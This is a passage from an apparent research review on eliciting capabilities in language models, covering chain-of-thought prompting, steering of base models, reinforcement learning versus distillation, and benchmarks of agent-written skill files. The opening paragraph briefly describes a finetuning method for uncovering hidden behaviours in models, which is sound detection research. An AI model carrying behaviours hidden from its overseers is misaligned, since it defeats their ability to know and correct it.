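One needs a comparison to judge whether retraining was easy. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that updates only a random fraction of a model's weights, usually for 100 steps. It then divides the model's score for the behaviour by the score reached when all the weights are trained for the same number of steps. If the ratio is near 1 even when few weights can change, the behaviour was easy to bring about. The researchers run the same procedure on control models of similar size that they believe lack the behaviour. If the controls learn it just as easily, the ease of training doesn't show that the behaviour was hidden in the original model.

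Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, let the word "elicitation" cover some retraining. They ask what a model could practically produce beforehand, given a limited number of samples and a limited search. Training that makes such behaviour more frequent elicits it, whereas training that brings other behaviour within reach creates a capability. Much training with rewards keeps the new model close to the old one, and in the ideal case the new probability q of an answer y is

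q(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

where p₀ is the old probability, R is the reward, and β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its old behaviour. Suppose that a good answer starts at 0.1% and a common bad answer at 50%. The good answer becomes as likely as the bad one when its reward is higher by β × ln 500, or about 6.2β. The score may then jump, although the old model already gave the good answer once in a thousand tries.

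Under Harding and Sharadin's rule, a different model now gives the good answer. Under Li and Liu's distinction, the old model could have reached that answer with enough attempts and a way to recognise it. The two views concern different questions, so they do not conflict.

People can teach a model without changing its weights, because a long enough prompt can, in principle, replace a training set. *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques* (2025) proves that a base model with the fine-tuning examples in its prompt can approximate the fine-tuned model. The proof assumes unlimited computing power, so it is little evidence of what happens in practice.

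### By default, by trial or by foresight

A model can bring about the right conditions in three ways, each more demanding than the last. It does so by default if training has made the useful behaviour a habit. It does so by trial if it makes several attempts and uses a checker (some test of success) to keep what works. It does so by foresight if it identifies what the task requires and arranges for it before making an attempt.

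These ways leave different traces. An agent that writes a plan for every task, including trivial ones, has a habit. If the agent finds good plans by trial, it should do much worse when the tester removes the checker. Foresight should show in the first attempt, with preparations that change when the needs of the task change and stay the same when only the wording does. This applies Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test to the preparation instead of the answer. A finely tuned habit could pass it on familiar tasks, so unfamiliar ones are better evidence. (Whether models know enough about themselves for foresight is a question for separate experiments.)

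Through repeated attempts, a model can produce behaviour it doesn't usually show, but how far this goes depends on how the attempts are checked. Li and Liu distinguish between behaviour that appears under ordinary sampling, behaviour that appears only in many samples, and behaviour that requires a series of unlikely steps. Suppose a task needs five steps in a row and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. If it can check only the final result, it succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts. If it can check each step and repeat the ones that fail, it needs an average of ten tries per step, or fifty in all.

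*Skill∞* (2026) suggests that trial currently works better than foresight for writing skill files. On SkillsBench, an agent solved 45.5% of tasks without any skill file and 42.9% with files it generated itself. It solved 60.7% with files that an automatic procedure had optimised from a generic starting point, compared with 56.4% with files written by human experts. However, people designed the optimisation procedure, and the 60.7% would count as self-elicitation by trial only if the agent had set up the procedure itself.

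### Six cases

An instruction to reason counts as human help when a person appends it. The instruction usually carries no knowledge about the task, so it elicits a capability rather than teaching one. The model writes all the reasoning, but the person has added to its starting input. To conclude that the capability is prompt-dependent, a tester would also have to show that the model fails without the instruction.

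*A reasoning model reasons without being asked.* This is self-elicitation by default. The reasoning counts as the model's own even though developers trained the model to do it, because all of a model's abilities come from training, and if that disqualified them, no model would have any of its own. This applies only to the reasoning model, since the base model it was made from is a different model and may still need a prompt. If the user has to switch reasoning on for a particular task, the case is closer to an appended instruction.

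When a developer's scaffold forces a model to plan, the model is getting human help, although it produces the plan's content itself. The product as a whole is still self-eliciting, since the customer supplies only the task. Anyone reporting such a result should say whether it describes the model or the product. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* recommends reporting assisted and autonomous performance separately. In its test of a small model with 1.2 billion parameters, the scaffold accounted for nearly all of the recall (the share of targets the system found).

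An agent that writes itself notes is engaged in self-elicitation if nobody told it to take notes or what to put in them. This is true even if an ordinary program stores the notes and returns them later. Recording which attempts failed is part of trial and error, while listing what a long task will require before starting it is a sign of foresight. If a note records an error message or a fact from a web page, the agent has learned something from its surroundings, so its success doesn't show that the knowledge was in the weights.

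*One copy of a model prompts another.* Whether the copies are one subject or two is disputed. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) considers three established candidates for the subject: the model in general, the hardware that runs it, and the model as it takes part in a single conversation. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports a scheme of six, including the weights, the collective and the scaffolded system. If the subject is the model in a single conversation, one copy is helping something other than itself. But these works are about where a mind or a self might be, and a tester who wants to know what a set of weights can do doesn't need to settle that.

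Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and weights, so by their criterion both copies are the same model. The case is self-elicitation if the copy that writes the prompt had only the starting input and decided on its own to call the other copy. If a developer's program connected the two, the verdict is the same as for the forced plan.

Help from a different model is outside help. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) describes SKILL-KD, which compares a student model's failed run with a teacher's run on the same task and turns the difference into written guidance. If the teacher is a stronger model, that guidance may contain things the student could not have written.

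*An agent finds a useful human-written file on disk.* The definition could be read either way, because the agent's own output opens the file but a person wrote its contents. It seems best to credit the agent with finding the help and the person with providing it. If success depends on instructions somebody wrote for that kind of task, the capability is not self-reached, because the hint was already in the environment. A general manual that nobody put there for the task is harder to classify, but calling the result self-reached seems fair as long as the claim mentions the manual.

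Liu and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of skill files depends on the agent finding them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 35.4% of 84 SkillsBench tasks without skill files, and 55.4% when the researchers told it to load all the files written for the task. It solved 51.2% when it could choose which of those files to load, and 40.1% when it had to search for them among some 34,000 others. The files could thus add 20 points, but the agent gained fewer than 5 when it had to search for them. The researchers ran each task only three times, so differences of three or four points may be noise, but the fall from 55.4% to 40.1% is much larger.

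## Reasoning that the model writes for itself

Researchers have studied written reasoning for longer than most other eliciting conditions. In 2022 a person had to ask a model for it, but developers now train reasoning models to write, without being asked, a long chain of thought before they answer. Experiments from before and after this change help separate what models could already do from what the training added.

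### The instruction to think step by step

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of writing "Let's think step by step" after each question and letting the model continue. They then added a second prompt, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", to get an answer they could score. In the comparison condition, they asked for the answer immediately. Their main model was text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that could follow instructions.

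The sentence raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set of school maths problems. PaLM, a larger model from Google, improved by similar amounts. The sentence made little difference on problems that didn't need several steps. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. Small models did not benefit.

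One of the largest gains came partly from how the answers were scored. In a task where the model must say whether a coin is still heads up after four people have each flipped it or left it alone, accuracy rose from 12.8% without reasoning to 91.4% with it, but guessing would give about 50%. With a different phrase asking for the final answer, accuracy was 53.8% without reasoning and 87.8% with it, so the gain shrank by more than half. The same change barely affected the gains on MultiArith and GSM8K.

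Kojima and colleagues also compared sixteen phrases on MultiArith. Accuracy was 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel." and 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!", close to the 17.7% without any phrase, so adding words was not enough to improve it. The single word "First," gave 77.3%, almost as much as the full instruction. "First," is a natural opening for a list of steps, not an instruction, and the model could have written it itself.

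### Reasoning paths that need no instruction

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, looked for such openings among the responses a model could have given. They used PaLM-2 Large, a base model, trained only to predict text. Its input was the question, with the letters Q and A marking where the question and answer began. The usual procedure, greedy decoding, picks the most probable token at every step. Wang and Zhou instead started a response with each of the ten most probable first tokens and continued greedily, producing ten answers per question.

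In one problem, a glass costs $5, every second glass costs 60% of that, and someone wants 16. The greedy path gave the wrong answer, $60. The path from the tenth most probable first token began "We can calculate the price" and reached the right answer, $64. Asked whether the actor Nicolas Cage was born in an even or an odd year, the model answered "odd" on the greedy path. Another path began with the year, 1964, and gave the correct answer, even.

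Most of the ten paths are still wrong, so the method needs a way to choose among them. For each path Wang and Zhou calculated

Δ = average over the answer's tokens of (p₁ − p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most probable token and the runner-up. Δ is large when the model strongly prefers one answer. It was 0.029 for the wrong $60 and 0.994 for the right $64. On the first 100 problems of GSM8K, 88% of the paths with the highest Δ contained a chain of thought, and choosing by Δ gave 72% accuracy, compared with 44% for greedy decoding. Choosing the path whose text was most probable overall gave only 37%.

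On GSM8K as a whole, accuracy rose from 34.8% to 63.2%. An instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 67.8%, so the base model could already do most of what the tuned version did. Ordinary random sampling seldom brought this ability out, because the first token nearly always began a direct answer. A majority vote over ten sampled answers reached only 40.6%. In the earlier formula's terms, the model had a high chance of success after a useful opening but a low chance of writing one.

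The method worked less well as problems grew longer. With two possible coin flips it raised accuracy from 70% to 94%, but with three, only from 53% to 57%. Wang and Zhou found far fewer correct paths for problems that took three or more steps than for those that took one or two. They suggest that on such tasks the worked examples in human-written prompts do teach the model a procedure, because the model mostly copies their pattern.

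This is not self-elicitation, even though nobody gave PaLM-2 a hint in words, because the researchers' program forced the model to start with tokens it would not have chosen and then picked the answer by a rule they had devised. The reasoning, and the confidence used to identify it, did come from the model. The instruction "Let's think step by step" also worked better, with the same model scoring 75.1% from a single answer, compared with 63.2% from ten paths without the instruction.

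### Steps from the base model, timing from the reasoning model

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) studied nine pairs of models to find out what a reasoning model has learned that its base model lacks. Four of the reasoning models, called Open-Reasoner-Zero, were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. Another four were trained by distillation, learning to imitate reasoning written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The ninth, QwQ-32B, had both kinds of training.

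The researchers first sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's chains of thought into 5 to 15 kinds, aiming to capture operations such as checking a result, going back to an earlier point or setting a subgoal. A small network grouped the sentences by the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, and a language model then described each group. The researchers checked these descriptions against labels from human annotators, and for one of the reasoning models 14 of the 15 matched.

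For each kind of step, they then looked for a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes the base model towards that kind of step when added to the model's activations. They fed the reasoning model's text to the base model and found where the two models would have continued differently. They adjusted the vectors until the base model gave a higher probability to the token the reasoning model preferred.

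Finally, they built a hybrid that runs both models side by side. Where the two agree on the next token, the hybrid writes it. Where they disagree, a classifier reads the reasoning model's activations and decides which kind of step is due. The program adds the corresponding vector to the base model, and the base model writes the token. The researchers measured success as the share of the performance gap that the hybrid closed:

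recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning − base)

The table gives some of the results on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style maths problems. The three largest reasoning models all come from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
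| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

On three sets of maths problems, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for the models trained with reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distilled models, but their results average to that only if QwQ-32B is included. The four purely distilled models average about 8.5%. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps its base model can already perform, whereas distillation adds new steps or changes existing ones.

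Recovery averaged 76% but varied widely between models. For the two smaller models trained with reinforcement learning, it averaged 88%. For the 7B and 32B models, it was about 90% on GSM8K but about 52% on the two harder sets. So in the larger models, the hybrid missed close to half of the gain from reinforcement learning on harder problems. The missing part might be new skill, or a use of old skills that a dozen vectors are too crude to capture. The low figures for distillation are open to the same doubt because, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, their method of finding vectors may have failed there.

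Tests with parts of the hybrid disabled support the claim that both the vectors and their timing matter. These tests used the 1.5B and 32B models trained with reinforcement learning, where the full hybrid recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500. Recovery fell to 20–28% with a randomly chosen kind of step, and the hybrid did worse than the base model with random vectors of the same size. Steering at random places in the text also made the smaller model do worse than its base model, but the larger one still recovered 28%.

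In the full hybrid, the reasoning model alone determines when each step is used. The base model can carry out the steps, but it does not use them at the right moments on its own. Qwen2.5-32B by itself still scores 61% on MATH500.

The reasoning model may also contribute more than timing. Whenever the two models disagree, the hybrid gets a signal that a better solver would write something else at that point. Venhoff and colleagues argue that the interventions are too few to pass on answers, since they affect only 5–12% of tokens in these pairs. In principle, though, choosing among 15 vectors at 60 places in a 1,000-token solution can convey up to 60 × log₂ 15, or about 234 bits, and a three-digit answer takes only about ten. The choice of vectors seems unlikely to encode answers, but the interventions may well steer the base model away from errors. To show that a base model could time its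 own steps, researchers would need a classifier that uses the base model's activations instead.

### Learning whether to reason at all

Developers can also train the choice between reasoning and answering directly. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, did this with a distilled model of 1.5 billion parameters. An earlier copy of the model first attempts each problem several times, which gives a success rate and an average length τ. In training, a wrong answer earns no bonus, a correct direct answer earns the full bonus, and a correct answer after T tokens of reasoning earns the fraction

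λ = exp(−αT/τ)

where α is 0.9 times the earlier success rate. If the model always solved a problem before, reasoning at the usual length reduces the bonus to 41% of its full value. If it solved the problem one time in ten, the same relative length leaves 91%. Long reasoning is thus expensive on easy problems and cheap on hard ones.

On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in three attempts rose from 46% to 56%, while the average answer became 28% shorter. On easier school problems, accuracy rose from 79.4% to 85.7%, but answers grew from 590 tokens to 1,052. The trained model chooses whether to reason, but during training the program made that choice at random, half the time each way, to keep the model from settling on reasoning every time.

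The results do not show that learning to choose is better than learning to reason well. DeepScaleR-Preview, a model trained on the same problems without this reward, solved 58% of the 2024 AIME problems under the same scoring, and its answers were shorter than those of Shim and colleagues' model.

### The word "Wait"

Models may also be able to notice their own mistakes but seldom do so unprompted. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Models often corrected the error in the user's message but carried on from it in their own answer. Tsui calls this a blind spot and measured it at 64.5% on average across fourteen non-reasoning models. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

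This is strong evidence that the models had the knowledge to correct the errors. It also fits what Venhoff and colleagues found, because the word adds no mathematics and only prompts a different kind of step. Tsui suggests that the examples such models learn from rarely contain an error followed by a correction, whereas reinforcement learning rewards a model for recovering from its mistakes.

However, "Wait" carries some information if a tester adds it only where there is an error. A model that treated the word as a sign of an error would do well on such a test, but might change correct answers to wrong ones elsewhere. Kojima and colleagues did see text-davinci-002 reach the right answer, continue with unnecessary steps and change to a wrong one.

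Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, used the word without this advantage. Whenever their reasoning model was about to stop, their program could add "Wait" to make it continue, whether or not its answer was right. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 50% to 57%, an increase of two problems out of thirty, so the gain is much less certain than Tsui's. In both studies, a person or a program supplied the word. When a reasoning model writes "Wait" unprompted and then corrects itself, it elicits the correction from itself.

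### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If reinforcement learning mostly teaches timing, then a base model should be able to solve the same problems when it happens to start well. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a similar prediction in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, and measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when given tens or hundreds. Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes existing reasoning more likely and can narrow the range of problems a model can solve. Models distilled from a stronger teacher did solve problems that their base models could not.

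A better model can score lower on this measure. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a set on any attempt, while its trained version always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 60% of the problems and the base model solves about 5%. With a hundred attempts, the base model solves about 99% of the problems at least once, and the trained model still solves 60%.

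Critics replied that many attempts also give a model many chances to guess. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a base model may reach the correct one through faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By this measure, the trained model in its main comparison kept its lead on AIME problems even with many attempts. Yue and colleagues had checked solutions to some of the hardest problems by hand and found that the base models usually produced at least one sound solution, so guessing probably explains only part of their result.

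*ProRL* (2025) suggests that the training Yue and colleagues examined may have been too short or too narrow. It describes a 1.5B model trained for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, logic puzzles and other tasks. On some of these tasks, the trained model succeeded where the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had.

Venhoff and colleagues cite further evidence for the other side. In one study, training on a single well-chosen example markedly improved a model's reasoning. In another, a very small adjustment to the weights recovered 73–90% of a reasoning model's performance. Changes this small would be unlikely to teach a model much mathematics.

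Part of the disagreement is about how likely a model must be to solve a problem before it counts as able to. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* sorts problems by that probability. The model practically never solves problems below a tiny bound ε, reliably solves those above a higher bound δ, and occasionally solves those in between. Yue and colleagues ask whether training raises problems from below ε, while a user cares more about whether it raises them above δ.

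The same improvement can look like an existing ability brought out or a new one created, depending on the length of the problem. Suppose that training only makes a model more reliable at steps it can already take, raising its chance of getting each one right from 60% to 95%, and that a solution fails if any step is wrong. On a ten-step problem, the chance of success rises from 0.6% to 60%. The base model would have a 79% chance of solving that problem at least once in 256 attempts, so the ability would probably count as already present under pass@256. On a thirty-step problem, the chance of success rises from about 1 in 4.5 million to 21%. The training would seem to have created this ability, because no practical number of attempts would reveal it in the base model.

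The reward could give the model new information about which answers are right. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) removed that source of information in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They had base models label a set of examples, then trained each model on its own labels. A program chose the labels by searching for a set in which the model could predict each label from the others and no two labels contradicted each other. The trained models judged whether solutions to maths problems were correct, and whether claims were true, as well as models trained on the correct labels.

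The method failed when Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that contain the word "sun". The model had no information about this preference, and its accuracy was no better than chance. Training without outside labels can therefore bring out a distinction the model already draws, but only if something leads the model to that distinction rather than another. Most of the tasks involved judging answers, so the results do not show whether a base model could train itself to solve long problems.

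### Whether writing reveals an ability or creates one

A chain of thought can bring out what a model can already do. A theorem about the architecture of language models suggests that writing one also lets a model solve some problems it otherwise couldn't.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, so a longer input leads to more computation but not to a longer series of steps that each depend on the one before. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that, in a single pass, such a network can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are those solvable by circuits of fixed depth and moderate size. The proof assumes that the precision of the network's numbers grows only slowly with the length of the input.

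In one task, a model is given the order of five different cups and a long list of shuffles, each of which rearranges all five, and it must give the final order. Most complexity theorists believe this problem lies outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can solve it in one pass for lists of every length. But a model that is allowed to write out its work can record the order after each shuffle, and that order becomes part of its input. Each new order depends only on the previous one and the next shuffle, which a fixed number of layers can handle, so a list of 1,000 shuffles takes 1,000 easy steps.

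Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) generalized this in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. If the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input's length, a transformer can solve problems like the cups problem. If the number can grow as any fixed power of that length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve within the same kind of limit on steps. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar result by a direct construction. To compute any circuit, the transformer writes the output of one simple gate at a time, looking back at the earlier values that gate needs.

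These theorems are about what a network could do with some setting of its weights, so they don't guarantee that training will find that setting. They also concern inputs of unlimited length. For any fixed number of shuffles, a large enough network could do the task in one pass. The theorems therefore cannot explain the gains that Kojima and colleagues measured on short problems. Tracking a coin is in TC⁰ for any number of flips, so the architecture did not require text-davinci-002 to write down its steps. The gains probably arose because the model had learned in training to take one step at a time but could not reliably do four at once.

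The cups example fits Harding and Sharadin's view that a chain of thought makes an attempt more likely to succeed but does not affect whether a model tries. A model could try to find the order of the cups and still fail on long lists, because one pass isn't enough. Writing the intermediate orders would then raise its chance of success without changing what it was trying to do.

Whether writing reveals or creates the ability depends on what counts as the model. If the model is a single pass through the network, writing creates the ability. If it is the same weights running in a program that feeds each token back as input, the ability was there from the start, and forbidding the model to write only stops it from using that ability. This is similar to a person who can multiply large numbers only with pencil and paper. The paper holds her intermediate results, but she has to work out what to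 write. By Harding and Sharadin's definition, the network has the ability, because the program that feeds its tokens back is only a background condition.

Harding and Sharadin's claim that a chain of thought doesn't change whether a model is trying is less secure. When PaLM-2 answered directly whether a celebrity was born in an even or an odd year, it was right 57% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Answers that depend so little on whether the birth year is even would mostly fail their behavioural test, so they would not count as attempts. With the paths that Wang and Zhou selected, which usually stated the year first, accuracy was 95% and most answers would count as attempts, so by that test writing the year changed whether the model was trying.

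Harding and Sharadin could reply that the direct answers were real attempts that had no chance of succeeding. Testing outputs alone cannot distinguish a hopeless attempt from no attempt. The car wash puzzle is harder to explain this way, because the model's own writing seems to have changed the task it was attempting, from judging a distance to getting the car washed.

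## Subgoals, notes and skills that the model writes for itself

A chain of thought mainly helps a model produce the answer that follows it. An agent that works for hours also needs text it can use later, such as a list of subgoals, notes on what it has tried, or a skill file for the next task of the same kind. Models can write all of these, but so far their skill files have usually helped less than those written by people, and in several studies they have not helped at all.

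### From subgoals to a library of skills

An agent's scaffold carries out each step that the model chooses and adds the result to the model's next input. Programming scaffolds such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex also give the model a tool for keeping a to-do list. If a user asks it to fix a bug, the model might write "reproduce the error", "find the function that causes it", "change the function" and "run the tests". The list is then part of the model's input at later steps, where it works much like a user's instruction. Once the model has reproduced the error, the list makes it more likely to look for the function next, rather than start editing at random.

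On a long task, the earlier steps may no longer fit in the input. *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose program replaces very long steps with summaries and, if that isn't enough, merges a stretch of steps into one summary. The agent keeps lasting notes separately, and the program does not shorten them. One note might record that a project uses fixed package versions. Each skill also has its own file of notes, for example on known failures, which the model sees again when it loads the skill.

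In *SoK*, a survey of such systems, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish skills from plans. A plan breaks down one task and normally lasts one session, whereas an agent keeps a skill and can reuse it. A skill therefore also needs conditions for when to use it and when to stop.

Voyager, an agent that Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023 to play the video game Minecraft, sets its own goals and turns its successes into skills. As Jiang and colleagues describe it, a curriculum mechanism proposes harder and harder tasks, and when the agent completes a new one, its solution becomes a candidate for the skill library. The skills are programs that, according to Lin and colleagues, the same language model writes and refines in response to what happens in the game.

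Voyager chose its own goals and wrote the programs it stored as skills, but people designed the loop that prompted its language model to do both. The system as a whole therefore elicits its own skills, but the model inside it doesn't do so unaided. Minecraft is also a favourable setting because the game quickly shows whether a program has worked.

### Expert-written and self-written skills compared

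SkillsBench offers the most direct comparison of human and self-written help. Li and colleagues ran its 87 tasks with and without expert-written skill files, using 18 combinations of model and scaffold. The files raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. For three combinations, the researchers also tested files that the model had written itself.

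| Scaffold and model | No skill files | Written by the model | Written by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The models' own files lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points. In the first of two sessions, the model received the task, its working environment and a guide from Anthropic on writing skill files. Its instructions were to write files that would save a fresh agent repeated work, not to solve the task. In the second session, a new agent received the original task and the files, but none of the reasoning behind them. With Claude Code, the model wrote new files for every run, but with the other two scaffolds it wrote them once per task and the agent reused them.

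The experiment only partly tests self-elicitation, because a person told the model to write the skill files and the guide explained how. The agents without skill files could still plan and take notes as usual, so their scores already include whatever self-elicitation they do by habit. The experiment therefore measures whether an extra document, written on request, improves on those scores.

Li and colleagues examined a small number of runs in detail, choosing tasks where the conditions differed most, and found three main causes of the poor results. One was that the agent often never found the files. In ten of twelve runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, it neither opened nor mentioned them. The scaffolds have a built-in way to bring expert-written files to the agent's attention, but it did not work for these files.

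With Claude Code, writing the skill files sometimes took the place of work on the task. One task was to convert a 3D scene to another file format. The model produced and checked a correct conversion while preparing its skill file, but saved it only in a temporary folder because it had instructions not to solve the task. The run ended before it submitted anything. Agents passed this task when they had no skill files and when they had the experts' files.

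The third cause was confident error. In one self-written file, the model stated that the coordinates in a 3D scan were in millimetres, and the agent ran the accompanying script without questioning it. The mass it submitted was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The experts had warned against this assumption in their file. However, ten days after these runs, the maintainers changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too, so the model's interpretation may have been reasonable.

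These causes explain why the files didn't help, but they are a weaker explanation for why scores fell. A file that the agent never opens shouldn't change the agent's score. Yet scores fell most with Codex and Gemini CLI, where the audited agents mostly ignored the files. The model had also written these files in advance, so writing them took no time from the task. The few missing runs could account for at most about three points, and differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, so part of the loss remains unexplained.

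In an earlier version of the study, which Jiang and colleagues cite, expert-written files raised scores by 16.2 points and self-written files lowered them by only 1.3. The gain from expert-written files was nearly the same in the later version, but the loss from self-written files was about six to nine times larger. The models also changed between versions, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the size of the loss depends heavily on the set-up. The evidence that self-written files didn't help is stronger than the evidence that they did harm.

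The clearest success for a self-written file came on a task to fix a web page whose layout shifted. Claude Code passed with its own file and failed with the one written by experts. While writing its file, the model identified the faulty components and worked out an order for fixing them. Li and colleagues count this as leakage, because the file was closer to an answer key than to a reusable procedure. But if the model found these details in the page itself, the case is a good example of self-elicitation, because the model worked out what the task required, wrote it down and used it in a new session.

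### When the agent does read its own files

Skill documents that an agent writes for itself may not help even when it loads them. *FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) tested agents on investment tasks such as choosing the weights of a portfolio or estimating its losses in a crisis. In one condition, the agent had to write one to three skill documents and then load them before answering, all within one session. It loaded them in 97.7% of cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean score across eight models was 0.371 with these documents and 0.366 without them, a difference that could easily be zero. These means exclude a ninth model, which scored zero throughout. With its own documents, the agent also typically used twice as many tokens, about 40,000 instead of 20,000.

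An expert-written package raised the score to 0.528, but it included tested programs as well as instructions, and the agents without skills did not have those programs. An optimiser needs a table of 900 numbers to choose among 30 shares. A model that writes out the table itself may change the last digits enough to alter the answer, whereas the package's programs passed the numbers on directly. On the simplest version of this task, the mean score was 0.247 without help, 0.236 with the agent's own documents and 0.719 with the package. Much of the package's advantage may therefore come from working software, which written advice could hardly have replaced.

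The agents' own documents did produce a small but statistically reliable gain of 0.034 in risk management. Most of the gain came from checking whether a portfolio followed its rules and proposing trades to correct violations. A simple checklist may be enough to help with such tasks.

A plausible reason the overall gain was so small is that a document a model writes and rereads in the same session is in effect a longer chain of thought. It can contain only what the model would think of at that point, and a capable model may already have reasoned along the same lines.

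*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) tested model-written skills by putting them directly into the prompt, so the agent did not have to find them, and got a similar result. Across 56 tasks and nine model configurations, neither the full skill nor any version with parts removed significantly outperformed the task description alone. A control text of the same length did about as well as the skill. The advice was redundant on tasks the agents already did well, and on the hardest tasks their statistical reasoning was too weak for it to help. On tasks of intermediate difficulty, some of the advice conflicted. Each skill covered a whole family of tasks, so more specific skills might do better.

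### Instruction files for code repositories

Programmers often store a similar file, called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with a project's code. It typically contains a description of the project and instructions for running its tests, and the agent loads it at the start of every session. More than 60,000 public projects have an AGENTS.md file, and several scaffolds have a command that makes the agent write one.

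*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested such files with four models on 300 programming tasks from popular projects and 138 from 12 less well-known projects whose developers had supplied instruction files. Files written by the agents lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second. Neither drop was statistically significant, but the files raised costs by 20% and 23%. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4%, which wasn't significant either, but they did significantly better than the agents' files.

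The agents acted on the instructions. They used one package-management tool 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files. Most of the files that agents wrote contained an overview of the project, but agents took about as many steps to reach the relevant code with the overview as without it. Using a stronger model to write the file did not reliably help.

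A model that reads through a project in advance seems to write down mostly what an agent could find for itself when needed. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) supports this. In its tests of two agents on real projects, failures came from a lack of skill in writing the code rather than missing knowledge of the project. A real AGENTS.md file did not turn a near miss into a success for either agent.

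Notes written in advance are more useful when there is a lot of text to search. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?*, asked agents questions about whole books and gave some of them an index of the chapters with descriptions. With a single book, the index did not improve the Codex agent's accuracy, because the agent already searched the text for the names in the question. With twenty books, the index raised the agent's score on open questions in English from 0.26 to 0.46. A program following a human-written recipe divided the books and organised the index, but a language model wrote the descriptions that the agent used to decide where to look.

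### Learning from attempts

In the experiments on SkillsBench, finance and code repositories, the model wrote its files before trying the task. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* treats skills drawn from experience as a separate family, whose advantage is that they reflect what happened when an agent acted.

Lin and colleagues tested this approach with GPT-5.5 on 75 SkillsBench tasks. Their agent first tried each task without help. If a run succeeded, the agent turned the record of that run into a skill file, then tried the same task five more times with the file. The agent scored 46.95% without skill files, 53.42% with its own and 59.67% with human-written ones. Codex and Claude Code, running the same model, gained only 2.7 and 1.8 points from their own files.

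The agent produced no usable file for 28 of the 75 tasks, so these counted as zero in the self-written condition. The published averages imply that it also scored zero on them without files. It averaged 74.92% without files on the other 47 tasks, and 47/75 × 74.92% = 46.95%, which is its overall score without files. Any gain from self-written files therefore came from those 47 tasks.

On the 47 tasks, the agent's own files raised its score from 74.9% to 85.2%, compared with 81.2% for human-written files. But the same arithmetic implies that human-written files raised its score on the other 28 tasks from zero to about 24%. The agent's own files made it more reliable at tasks it could already do, but the human-written files also let it solve some new ones, perhaps because they contained things it didn't know.

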